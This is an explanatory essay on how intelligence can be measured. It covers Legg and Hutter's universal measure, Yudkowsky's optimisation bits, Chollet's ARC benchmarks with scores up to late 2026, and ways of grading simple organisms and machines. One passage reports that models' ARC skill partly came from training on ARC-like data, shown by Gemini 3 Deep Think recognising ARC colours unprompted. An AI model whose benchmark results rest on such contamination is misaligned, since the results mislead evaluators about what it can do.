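Legg and Hutter knew about this dependence and had a partial defence. Any universal computer can run a translator for any other, so K changes by at most the length of the translator when the machine changes. This hardly matters for a string of millions of bits. But the formula uses 2^(−K), so a translator 100 bits long allows a weight to change by a factor of up to 2^100. The defence is weakest for environments with short programs, which carry most of the weight. Switching reference machines can even reverse which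 of two agents scores as more intelligent, whereas switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the unit and the zero but never which of two rooms is warmer. In Stevens's terms, Υ is not even an ordinal scale until people agree on a machine.

Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless someone restricts the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter then worked out how severe the bias can be. They take any computable policy, such as one that guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly, and construct a machine on which a very short program describes a trap. The trap looks like an ordinary world as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent deviates. An AIXI built on this machine starts out giving the trap a high probability. While it follows the policy, its observations fit the trap as well as the ordinary world, so no evidence lowers that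 probability. It therefore keeps to the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. In the guessing example, it gets only a third of the bits right, which is worse than random guessing. Measured on an ordinary machine, such an AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

Changing the measure's weights can also give an unchanged AIXI a score near zero. Suppose 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores below 0.001, every agent with a different first action scores above 0.999, and no agent scores in between. Similarly, for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a universal Turing machine whose weights give that policy nearly the highest possible score.

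Agents can't be ranked by dominance when all computable environments are included. Under this standard, which needs no weights, one agent is more intelligent than another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other, because wherever two agents act differently, some environment rewards the first forever after that choice and gives the second nothing.

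### Replies to Leike and Hutter's result

Leike and Hutter agree that these machines are contrived and hope that their examples will help in the search for a natural one, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to rank universal machines by how easily they simulate one another and found no stable ranking. One could instead require short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and a trusted one, but the choice of trusted machine would then need justifying. The requirement also may not exclude much, since with a tolerance of 0.001 the machine with the trap needs only about 10 bits to run ordinary programs.

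One could also choose a machine that resembles the real world. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that a machine like the Lisp programming language would favour environments made of lists, and one like Prolog would favour logical rules. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics would favour the sort of problems found in the real world, but would be much harder to build. This seems the most promising reply to worries about bias, but it gives up part of the original aim, since the score would then measure success in worlds like ours and not in worlds generally.

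Legg and Veness also expect very powerful agents to score well on any machine if they can practise on sample environments first. Practice helps only an agent that explores, and the AIXI in the trap example never does. Tor Lattimore designed a variant that explores deliberately, and its results, averaged over time, approach the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the machine. However, it sometimes takes actions that it estimates are very likely to be disastrous. An agent can also meet the standard of approaching the best possible results by walking into a trap, because there is then hardly any reward left to miss. The standard can't rank agents by degree, because an agent either meets it or fails it.

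### Computability, reward, cost and simplicity

K can't be computed in general. To be sure a program is the shortest, one would have to run all the shorter ones, and some of them never stop, with no general way to tell which. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition needn't be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although any actual test checks for only some regularities, and they would gain nothing by defining randomness as passing those tests. For practical work, Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a measure such as Levin's Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps has a Kt of 60, while a 35-bit program that does the same job in 2^10 steps has a Kt of 45, so it counts as simpler. Using Kt makes the intelligence measure computable, though still slow to compute.

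Another objection is that a single reward number can't represent every goal. Legg and Hutter reply that an environment can give reward for anything, such as winning a game or solving a puzzle. Trainers can't explain a trick to a dog, but they can teach it very different tricks with the same treats. Legg and Hutter admit that the universe doesn't hand out rewards, so an exact model would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world. They include this system in the environment for simplicity. They can't put it under the agent's control, because the perfect agent would then award itself the maximum. Their reply works for agents that pursue the reward. A capable system that pursues something else would score badly, and the score would not distinguish it from an incapable one. A low score may also mean that the subject never worked out what the task was, a difficulty familiar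 from animal research.

The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent that takes a century over each action scores the same as one that takes a second, because the environment waits for each action. The formula does favor agents that learn from fewer observations, since they collect more reward. Legg and Hutter defend ignoring computation on the grounds that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to resources. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person because its brain is smaller. They even accept Block's lookup machine as intelligent if its table is big enough to succeed across many environments. Leike and Hutter's proofs include a similar agent, which comes arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's actions for an initial period in a table. But the argument about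 the rat supports ignoring brain size more than it supports ignoring time, because a system that needs a century for each action can't achieve much in a world that keeps changing while it computes.

The most damaging objection in practice is that the simplest environments get nearly all the weight. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) calculates that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95% of the total, leaving 5% for all the interesting ones. An agent that solved every problem below 20 bits and none above would outscore one that did reasonably well on all of them, and a genius who was careless with trivial tasks would score badly. An environment that takes a long program to describe isn't necessarily hard, either. The paper describes one with two actions per cycle, in which a single sequence of moves leads to something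 complex and every other sequence leads to something trivial. If the sequence is 20 moves long, an agent that acts at random finds it about once in a million attempts, so it almost always ends up somewhere trivial.

Legg and Hutter answer that the weights have to fall off somehow, and that Occam's razor is the principled way to do it. They accept that betting on the simplest explanation can fail. In one of their examples, a questioner points to each of twenty $10 notes in turn, asks "Yes or No?", and hands over the note after every "Yes". By the thirteenth note an intelligent player says "Yes" without hesitation, and the questioner, who had planned this all along, shoots the player. The player was unlucky but no less intelligent. Occam's razor explains why an agent should expect simple worlds, but it does not follow that a test should consist almost entirely of trivial ones, and *Universal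 Intelligence* gives no separate argument for that. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### Turning the definition into a test

José Hernández-Orallo had built a simpler test in the 1990s. In his C-test, the test taker gives the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and each item has a computed complexity. People's scores on it correlated highly with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. But other researchers soon showed that specialised programs could do reasonably well on some IQ tests, which cast doubt on tests of this format. The C-test also can't measure exploration or planning, because the person taking it only watches a sequence and never acts.

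Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a test that any system could take, whatever its speed or intelligence. They call it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any point and still have a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. Difficulty adapts to the examinee so that the examiner does not spend most of the time on trivial environments. They replaced K with a computable relative of Kt and gave complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter had. They also required environments that respond quickly, separate good agents from bad ones, and are balanced so that random behaviour earns nothing on average.

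*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) set out to check whether a prototype would produce the expected difference in scores between people and Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to in each situation. *Comparing humans and AI agents* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, 2011) reported that people did no better than Q-learning in the trial. The environments were small worlds with 3, 6 or 9 locations, random connections between them, and a reward that moved along a fixed path.

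The more plausible reading of this result is that the test missed most of what intelligence is, since Q-learning in this form can do almost nothing that people do outside such worlds. Legg and Veness suspect that the random structure of the environments suited an algorithm better than a person. The result may instead support Legg and Hutter's suspicion that people are less universally intelligent than they suppose. But people checked early thermometers against touch before they trusted them, and no test of universal intelligence is yet trusted enough to overrule the common judgement that a person is more intelligent than a Q-learning program.

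Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula with their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They generate environments by writing random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. Longer programs are less likely to come up, so the sampling weights environments by simplicity without computing K. The first bit of each program decides whether to reverse all the rewards, which gives a random agent an AIQ of zero. They discard programs that run too long. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample, typically 10,000 programs.

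The test-takers were all programs, and when each had 100,000 cycles to learn an environment, their scores followed the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, followed by an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, then three increasingly refined versions of Q-learning. MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI, scored highest, and it consistently scored higher when it had more time to plan. With fewer learning cycles, MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the others kept their order. The length of a test can therefore change the ranking, as can the choice of reference machine.

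The results bear on two of the objections. Short programs did not dominate the sample, since just under 40% of the programs had 10 symbols or fewer and many had 20 or more. Environments from programs of about 30 symbols already looked incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. The results also hardly changed when they altered the machine slightly, for example by using a tape with 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5. That is some evidence that natural machines give similar results, but these were all variants of one language, and Legg and Veness call the dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem. They found it reassuring that BF was the first machine they tried. Their main evidence that AIQ measures intelligence is that it ranked the programs as they expected, but this kind of evidence would not help with systems whose order is in dispute.

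### Optimisation power in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposes a different formal measure, based on outcomes instead of rewards. It requires knowing an agent's preferences and having a way to count possible outcomes. The measure starts with the proportion of all possible outcomes that the agent would rank at least as high as the one it achieved. The smaller this proportion, the more the agent has accomplished. The base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by the proportion gives the result in bits.

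Suppose a machine has ten on/off switches, which gives 1,024 possible settings, and an agent leaves them in the setting it ranks fourth best. Four of the 1,024 settings are at least that good, which is 1 in 256, or 1 in 2^8, so the agent has exerted 8 bits of optimisation power. The best setting would give 10 bits, the 512th best would give 1, and the worst would give 0. An agent choosing at random would reach 8 bits or more only once in 256 tries on average.

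This scale has a true zero and a unit with a fixed meaning, since each extra bit halves the proportion of outcomes that would have done as well. It doesn't by itself measure intelligence, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did. He defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation *across domains*, and the bits measure neither efficiency nor breadth across domains. Readers who commented on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave examples in which optimisation power and intelligence differ. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account can bring about much less likely outcomes than Einstein can, without being more intelligent. An AI that wants only to prevent one coin from landing heads can exert at most about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then builds a huge structure around the sun to make sure the coin is gone.

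Another commenter compared writing 10 million binary digits that are all the same with writing 10 million that play as a pleasant song. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings meet the first goal, so success counts for 9,999,999 bits. Far more strings meet the second, so success counts for fewer bits, yet the song is much harder for a person or a programmer to produce. Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only because people see at once that a short program solves it. For someone who could only try random strings, it would be the harder of the two. He considers the amount of optimisation the basic quantity, and how impressive a feat seems to people a more complicated one built on it. This answer is consistent, but it means that the number of bits doesn't indicate how much intelligence a task requires.

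The measure also leaves out how much computing power an AI uses. In a later online discussion, *How to measure optimisation power*, one participant argued that the measure already accounts for this, because an AI that spends all its time calculating and never achieves anything scores zero. That argument covers an AI that fails, but two AIs that reach the same outcome still score the same, even if one used a thousand times as much computing power. Another participant thought AIQ was a much more reasonable approach.

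The count of outcomes plays the same role as Legg and Hutter's reference machine. In the switch example, all 1,024 settings had equal weight. If the switches were worn and would fall into one of the four best settings by themselves nine times out of ten, the same outcome would be worth only about 0.15 bits. We can observe how switches behave when nobody touches them, but there is no obvious way to say what would happen without any optimisation in a task like writing a book or running a company. One commenter wanted to define optimisation power relative to a whole class of problems, and another suggested choosing the class by simplicity on a simple reference machine. The result would look a lot like Legg and Hutter's formula and would depend on the choice of machine in the same way.

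## Intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

Legg and Hutter's formula and Yudkowsky's bits both measure what a system achieves, regardless of what made the achievement possible. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that we also have to look at how the system acquired its skill, and uses chess to show why. In 1973 the computer scientist Allen Newell listed the abilities people need to play chess, including planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers expected a machine to need them too. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, they realised that it didn't, and that they had learned little beyond how to build a chess program.

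In people, skill at chess goes with general ability because they have to learn the game, and the ability they use to learn it would also serve for many other things. A machine can instead be skilled because its developers wrote in the answers, as with Block's lookup machine, or supplied enough data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game with a good move for each, and in a new situation looks up the most similar one. Given unlimited practice, it will play any video game well, although it can handle only slight variations on what it has seen. Chollet considered OpenAI Five a real example of skill that came from large amounts of data. It beat top players at Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release ordinary players found ways to beat it reliably. It also played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the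 more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns its existing knowledge and its experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks. The tasks must also be unfamiliar to the system's developers, who could otherwise solve them in advance. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that our broad everyday notion of intelligence can be reduced to this, but accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of it. Chollet doesn't claim much more, since he offers the definition as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition.

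### The parts of the measure

For each task, the measure multiplies the skill a system reaches by the difficulty of generalising, and divides by what the system had to go on:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

It then averages the results over a set of tasks, called the scope, giving more weight to tasks that matter more. Someone has to choose both the tasks and the weights.

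Priors are what the system knows about the task at the start. Chollet measures them as a share of the information in the shortest program that does the task well enough, so a system that knows nothing relevant has priors of 0 and one that already contains the solution has priors of 1. Irrelevant knowledge adds almost nothing to the score. Experience is the relevant new information that practice offers, measured on the same scale. If a quick learner understands everything after ten rounds and a slow one needs a hundred, the measure counts only the quick learner's first ten rounds but all hundred of the slow learner's, so a slow learner's total can exceed 1.

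Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far a solution that works in the test must differ from the simplest one that worked in practice. Suppose the practice examples are −0.75, where the answer is "no", and 0.15, where it is "yes". The simplest rule is to answer "yes" only to numbers above zero. If the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "yes", that rule fails, but a program that stored both examples and copied the answer of the nearer one would succeed. Tasks on which the simplest rule also works in the test have a difficulty of 0 and add nothing to the score.

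An invented example shows how this differs from measuring success alone. A novice starts with priors of 0.2, gets experience worth 0.3 and reaches a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The novice's score is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 0.8. A slower novice with the same priors needs experience worth 1.4 to reach that skill, and scores 0.25. An expert who can no longer learn does the task perfectly from the beginning but scores 0, because they already knew the solution and the generalisation difficulty is therefore 0. The expert also scores 0 on any unfamiliar task, because they never become competent at it. A test of success at the familiar task would rank the expert above both novices.

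The result depends on when measurement begins. If it begins in childhood, the expert turned years of study into skill, perhaps very efficiently. The same question arises for AI. Chollet counts a program that trains game-playing networks as the intelligent system and each finished network as its product, no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. A language model that works out the rules of a new game while playing it doesn't fit either description neatly, because it is a product of training but is still learning.

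Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's relies on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it exactly. In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021) point out that it gives no usable number for generalisation difficulty. They propose a computable one, which compares the program a task needs with the most similar programs from training, but the result depends on one specially designed programming language. Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks, by how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill.

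### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet published a set of 1,000 puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with the 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the input into the output, then apply it to a new input by drawing the whole output grid exactly right within three tries. In one puzzle, a diagonal line grows until it hits a red obstacle and bounces off. In another, the answer is the shape that appears most often.

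The puzzles contain no words or pictures of real things, because Chollet wanted to hold prior knowledge constant across test takers. They assume only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people seem to have innately. It consists of the ideas that things hold together as objects and that some objects pursue goals, along with basic counting and geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule, so that memorising would not help, and Chollet kept 200 of the puzzles secret.

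The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet had set up with Mike Knoop, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new puzzles use the same grids but combine several rules. According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1 and about 300 seconds to solve one from ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on cells, but isn't told the controls, rules or goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people who had never seen the game. If the typical person finishes a level in 10 actions and an AI needs 20, the AI gets (10/20)², or 25%, and if it needs 100 it gets 1%. Later levels have more weight in the score. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking longer doesn't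 lower the score.

The foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. The "typical person" for a level is the median among those who completed it, so people who got stuck don't lower the standard. Half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

### The scores from 2020 to 2026

For years ARC-AGI-1 was very hard for AI. The program that won the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of operations that its developers had written by hand. General language models did worse, taking four years to go from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduces. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons step by step before it answers, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172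 times as much computation. Chollet wrote that o3 adapted to new tasks in a way no GPT model had before.

That result is now out of date, as are the 2025 scores in the table. The GPT-5 and Grok 4 scores are from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the Opus 4.5 score is from the Longterm Wiki's copy of the foundation's results. The figures from July 2026 onward are from ARC Prize's *Results*.

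| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Cost, where reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | 9.9% | – | $0.51 a puzzle (version 1), $0.73 (version 2) |
| August 2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about 16% | – | about $1 (version 1), $2 to $4 (version 2) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – | $2.20 a puzzle |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% | – |
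| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% | about $340 a game (version 3) |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% | – |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from half a per cent to almost 100% in under six months, partly because ARC Prize changed how it ran the test. The foundation's report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the game. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% in the standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes that it chooses to write down between moves. It scored up to 99.9% in OpenAI's harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning. The rise within the standard harness was from GPT-5.6's 7.8% in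 July to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in September.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* emphasizes this gap. Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness even with its reasoning setting at "none", higher than its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. But OpenAI's harness contains no information about the games. It lets the model remember its recent reasoning, as any human player does. If capability means what a properly equipped system can do, the higher score measures it better.

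People can also design a harness for particular games. With one from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's reply to such results, which is that a truly general AI shouldn't need task-specific human help when ordinary people manage without it.

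### How well the tests fit the definition

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 measure skill at new puzzles, the numerator of Chollet's fraction. They don't measure the denominator, priors and experience, but are supposed to keep it about equal for everyone tested. That is hard to believe for models trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet wrote in 2019 that nobody should use such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes.

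The foundation itself concluded that some of the models' skill came from developers training them, deliberately or not, on ARC-like data. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. A test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think gave evidence that something like this had happened. The puzzles reach the model as grids of numbers, and in its reasoning it matched the numbers to the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made only 25 of the 135 games public and deliberately made the secret ones different from them.

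ARC-AGI-3 is also closer to the definition because it counts the experience a player gets inside the game. Before the launch, the foundation expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Within this narrow range of tasks, it learned more efficiently than people do, unless we also count prior experience. Astra was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, while the human players had decades of experience seeing and handling things, and nobody has measured the two on one scale.

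Efficiency in these games may not predict performance on other tasks, and Chollet conceded in 2019 that ARC's validity in this sense had not been established. He suspected that a program that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations, but warned that this might prove as wrong as Newell's hopes for chess.

### Whether heavy computation counts as efficiency

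o3 needed 172 times as much computation for its last 12 points on ARC-AGI-1, which looks like the opposite of efficiency. By the 2019 definition it doesn't matter, because the formula has no term for computation. Chollet left it out deliberately, as information was the more useful thing to study at the time, and suggested that others might add computing time, energy or risk.

There is a case for leaving computation out of the formula. A physicist who thinks for ten years about three observations and then predicts the fourth has learned a great deal from very little data. But under the formula, so has a program that tests billions of candidate rules on three examples, which is how the winner of the 2020 ARC competition scored 20%. The *ARC-AGI-3* report lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should save, and then uses the number of actions as a proxy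 for all of them. That number can be a proxy for data and risk but not for computation, because a system can compute as much as it likes between actions without raising the count.

The foundation deals with this by reporting costs next to scores. It also limits spending in its competitions, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* mentions a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. The 2025 winner solved 24% of ARC-AGI-2 under such limits, while the best system without them reached 54% that December at $30 a puzzle. On ARC-AGI-3 the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished, so Astra's $340 a game was roughly twenty times as expensive. However, AI prices fall quickly, and a cost in dollars depends on the market as well as the machine. Reporting cost and score separately is more honest than merging them, but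 it doesn't always produce a ranking. In 2025 GPT-5 was cheaper than Grok 4 on both sets of puzzles but Grok 4 scored higher, and the definition doesn't determine which was more efficient.

### Whether the tests favour human minds

The test favours human abilities by design. Its designers reworked or dropped any game that fewer than two of the ten testers could finish, which removed anything people find nearly impossible. Chollet argues that a neutral scale like Legg and Hutter's is a mistake, because human intelligence is itself specialised. In experiments, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest route. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, much less well in three and hardly at all in four. Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People's scores at running, swimming and climbing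 are correlated, but even a very fit person couldn't function on the surface of Venus. He concludes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary".

The argument shows that a measure needs some scope, and tasks that matter to people are an obvious choice. It also means that a system with different starting assumptions will need more experience and look less intelligent. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception, not planning. The foundation had denied this, because Opus 4.6 could do well with the same input once it had the Duke harness. But that harness let the model process its record of the game with code, which may have compensated for poor perception. Models have since solved the games, so any such handicap was not permanent.

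### After each test was solved

Each time AI systems largely solved one version, the foundation turned to a harder one. It describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, so each new version has to test what people still do better. This looks like moving the goalposts, but Chollet responds with the same argument he makes about chess, that a machine can show a skill without the process that produces it in people.

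The tests are better at ruling AGI out than at confirming it. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, so a single kind of task that people learn easily and AI doesn't is enough to show that AGI hasn't arrived. Lukas Donkers, one of the game designers, made this point in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, before anyone had solved ARC-AGI-3. Chollet also said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. When scores did rise rapidly, the foundation called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI, because the games are small and closed, unlike the world. It then began to consider tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself.

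### Ranking by learning

Ranking systems by learning efficiency can reverse their order by skill, and the results of July 2026 may include a real example. GPT-5.6 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 5 on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but far lower on ARC-AGI-3, with 7.8% against 30.2%. The comparison is disputed. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI blamed the standard harness, which discarded its model's reasoning after each action. A reversal would not be paradoxical, and an employer and a forecaster could reasonably prefer different rankings, because the employer wants the work done now, while the forecaster may want to know how a system will cope with work that nobody has prepared it for.

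A scale of learning efficiency would also cover only a narrow range of systems. At the top, every game takes some minimum number of actions to finish, and ARC-AGI-3 gives hardly any extra credit for beating people, so it saturated soon after AI systems overtook humans. At the bottom, Chollet allows comparisons only on tasks that all the systems can learn, and only up to a level of skill that all of them can reach. A thermostat, a calculator and a chess engine with a fixed program can't learn anything, so they would all score zero, as would the expert who can't form new memories.

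## Simple machines, organisms and animals at the lower end of the scale

A thermostat and a stone both score zero on a scale of learning efficiency, although the thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C and the stone does nothing. The universal intelligence measure might distinguish them, but nobody can compute it exactly. Engineers, philosophers and biologists have proposed other ways to grade very simple systems, most of them based on how a system pursues a goal.

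### Purpose, prediction and the size of goals

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) sorts behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, so that one classification covers machines and animals. It separates passive behaviour, such as the flight of a thrown object, from active behaviour, in which the object supplies its own energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal. A clock's behaviour isn't purposeful, because its orderly movement works towards no final state, but the behaviour of a target-seeking torpedo is. Signals from the target keep correcting the torpedo's course, which is called negative feedback. A frog can't correct its strike at a fly this way, because the strike is over before its eyes could guide it.

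Behaviour with feedback may involve prediction. An amoeba just follows whatever attracts it, while a cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be. The cat predicts one path, which is first-order prediction. A person who throws a stone at a moving target has to predict two, the target's and the stone's, which is second-order prediction. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) suggests that a rat or dog probably can't manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that people might reach quite high orders.

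The order of prediction is close to a numerical scale, but the rest of the classification is a set of categories. Rosenblueth and his co-authors conceded that they arbitrarily chose one interesting feature for each division. The categories also apply to behaviours, so one animal can fall into several. A dog has to predict a ball's path to catch it, but a bloodhound on a trail predicts nothing, because it uses the scent only to find where to go next.

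In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996), the philosopher Daniel Dennett graded creatures by how they find out what works. A Darwinian creature has a fixed design, and if the design is bad, the creature dies. A Skinnerian creature, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, tries different actions and repeats the ones that are rewarded. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher Karl Popper, first tests actions in an inner model of the world, so it can reject bad ones without risking its life. A Gregorian creature, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, also uses thinking tools made by others, above all words. Each kind keeps the abilities of the one before, so the kinds form an order.

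The biologist Michael Levin rejects any sharp line between true cognition and "just physics". In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), he places systems on an "axis of persuadability" according to the most efficient way to change their behaviour. To change a clock's behaviour, someone has to alter its mechanism, but with a thermostat they only have to change the setting. Trainers can use rewards to teach a pigeon to tell videos of dance from videos of martial arts without knowing anything about its neurons, and a person may change course after hearing a good reason.

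Levin argues that only experiments can show where a system belongs on this axis. Supposing that a thermos knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold does not help predict its behavior. Gene networks look just as mechanical, but simulated ones have shown several kinds of learning. This suggests that biologists, who usually try to change these networks by altering the genes, might be able to train them with a sequence of stimuli.

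Levin also compares systems by their cognitive light cone, which he defines in an interview with Thought Economics as "the size of the biggest goal you can pursue". A microbe follows a chemical trail over tiny distances and short times. A rat plans ahead a little, but can't care about what happens in the next town two months from now. A person can work to influence what the planet will be like after they die.

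### Five systems compared

The table applies these proposals to five systems. The entries are judgements, and some depend on a single line of experiments.

| | Rosenblueth and colleagues | Dennett | Levin: easiest way to change its behaviour | Levin: size of its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Feedback, usually no prediction | Like a Darwinian creature, though people designed it | Turn the dial | One room, now |
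| Slime mould | Feedback, with signs of prediction | Darwinian, with some simple learning | Change its surroundings, or expose it to something repeatedly | Centimetres and hours |
| Bee | Feedback and prediction | Skinnerian, perhaps Popperian | Reward it with sugar water | Kilometres and days |
| Crow | Feedback and prediction | Popperian, with tools | Reward it with food | Its home range, at least hours ahead |
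| Language model | No feedback in a single answer; feedback and prediction when it works with tools | Some features of all four | Give it instructions and reasons | Depends on the task it has been given |

Simple systems are hard to keep in the lowest classes. A slime mould is a single giant cell, and Rosenblueth and colleagues would have classed it with the amoeba. But in 2008 Tetsu Saigusa and colleagues exposed slime moulds to cold, dry air three times at regular intervals, and many later slowed down when the next spell was due. Even some old wall thermostats predict in a sense, because a small heater beside the sensor makes them switch off the furnace just before the room is warm enough.

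Bees are difficult to classify for a different reason. Olli Loukola and colleagues reported in 2017 that bumblebees that had watched another bee move a distant ball to a target for a reward usually moved a nearer ball when their turn came. They may have compared the two options in advance, as a Popperian creature would, or simply gone to the nearest ball. The size of a honeybee's goals is also debatable, because late-summer foragers fill a store that will feed the colony in winter, after most of them have died. The goal seems to belong to the colony, which is possible under Levin's framework because it treats groups as possible agents.

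The proposals differ most in where they place language models. A model that answers a question in one go gets no feedback with which to correct its answer, so the 1943 classification puts its behaviour with the frog's strike, below the thermostat's. On the axis of persuadability, it is near people and above the crow. Dennett's order assumes that each ability builds on the one before, as it did in evolution, but developers trained language models in the reverse order, first on human text and then with rewards. The finished model can weigh several plans before it acts, like a Popperian creature, but its network usually stays fixed during use, like a Darwinian creature's design.

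Few people would call a bee and a crow equally intelligent, and Levin doesn't either, but they occupy the same place on his axis of persuadability because rewards work on both. He writes that the degree of cognition is "not a single parameter" and that any estimate of a system's intelligence depends partly on the observer's own limits. His continuum has no gaps, but it has several dimensions, so it doesn't provide the ranking a scale needs.

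### Why living species don't form a ladder

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists ranked animals on one line. In 1958, the psychologist Harry Harlow suggested that animals' ability to solve learning problems would roughly match their positions on the "phylogenetic scale", which ran from fish up to primates (quoted in Marino, 2024). The idea goes back to Aristotle's ordering of living things by perfection, later called the *scala naturae* or ladder of nature.

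William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked the idea of a single ladder of species in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1969). Evolution produced a branching tree, with all living species at the tips of its branches. Monkeys did not descend from cats, or cats from rats. Dewey (2007) writes that these species have been evolving separately for millions of years, so there is no reason to expect their mental capacities to form a smooth progression. Mental abilities can also develop far on a separate branch. The last common ancestor of ravens and apes lived more than 300 million years ago, but Simone Pika and colleagues (2020) found that young ravens performed about as well as adult apes on most of an adapted version of a test battery for apes.

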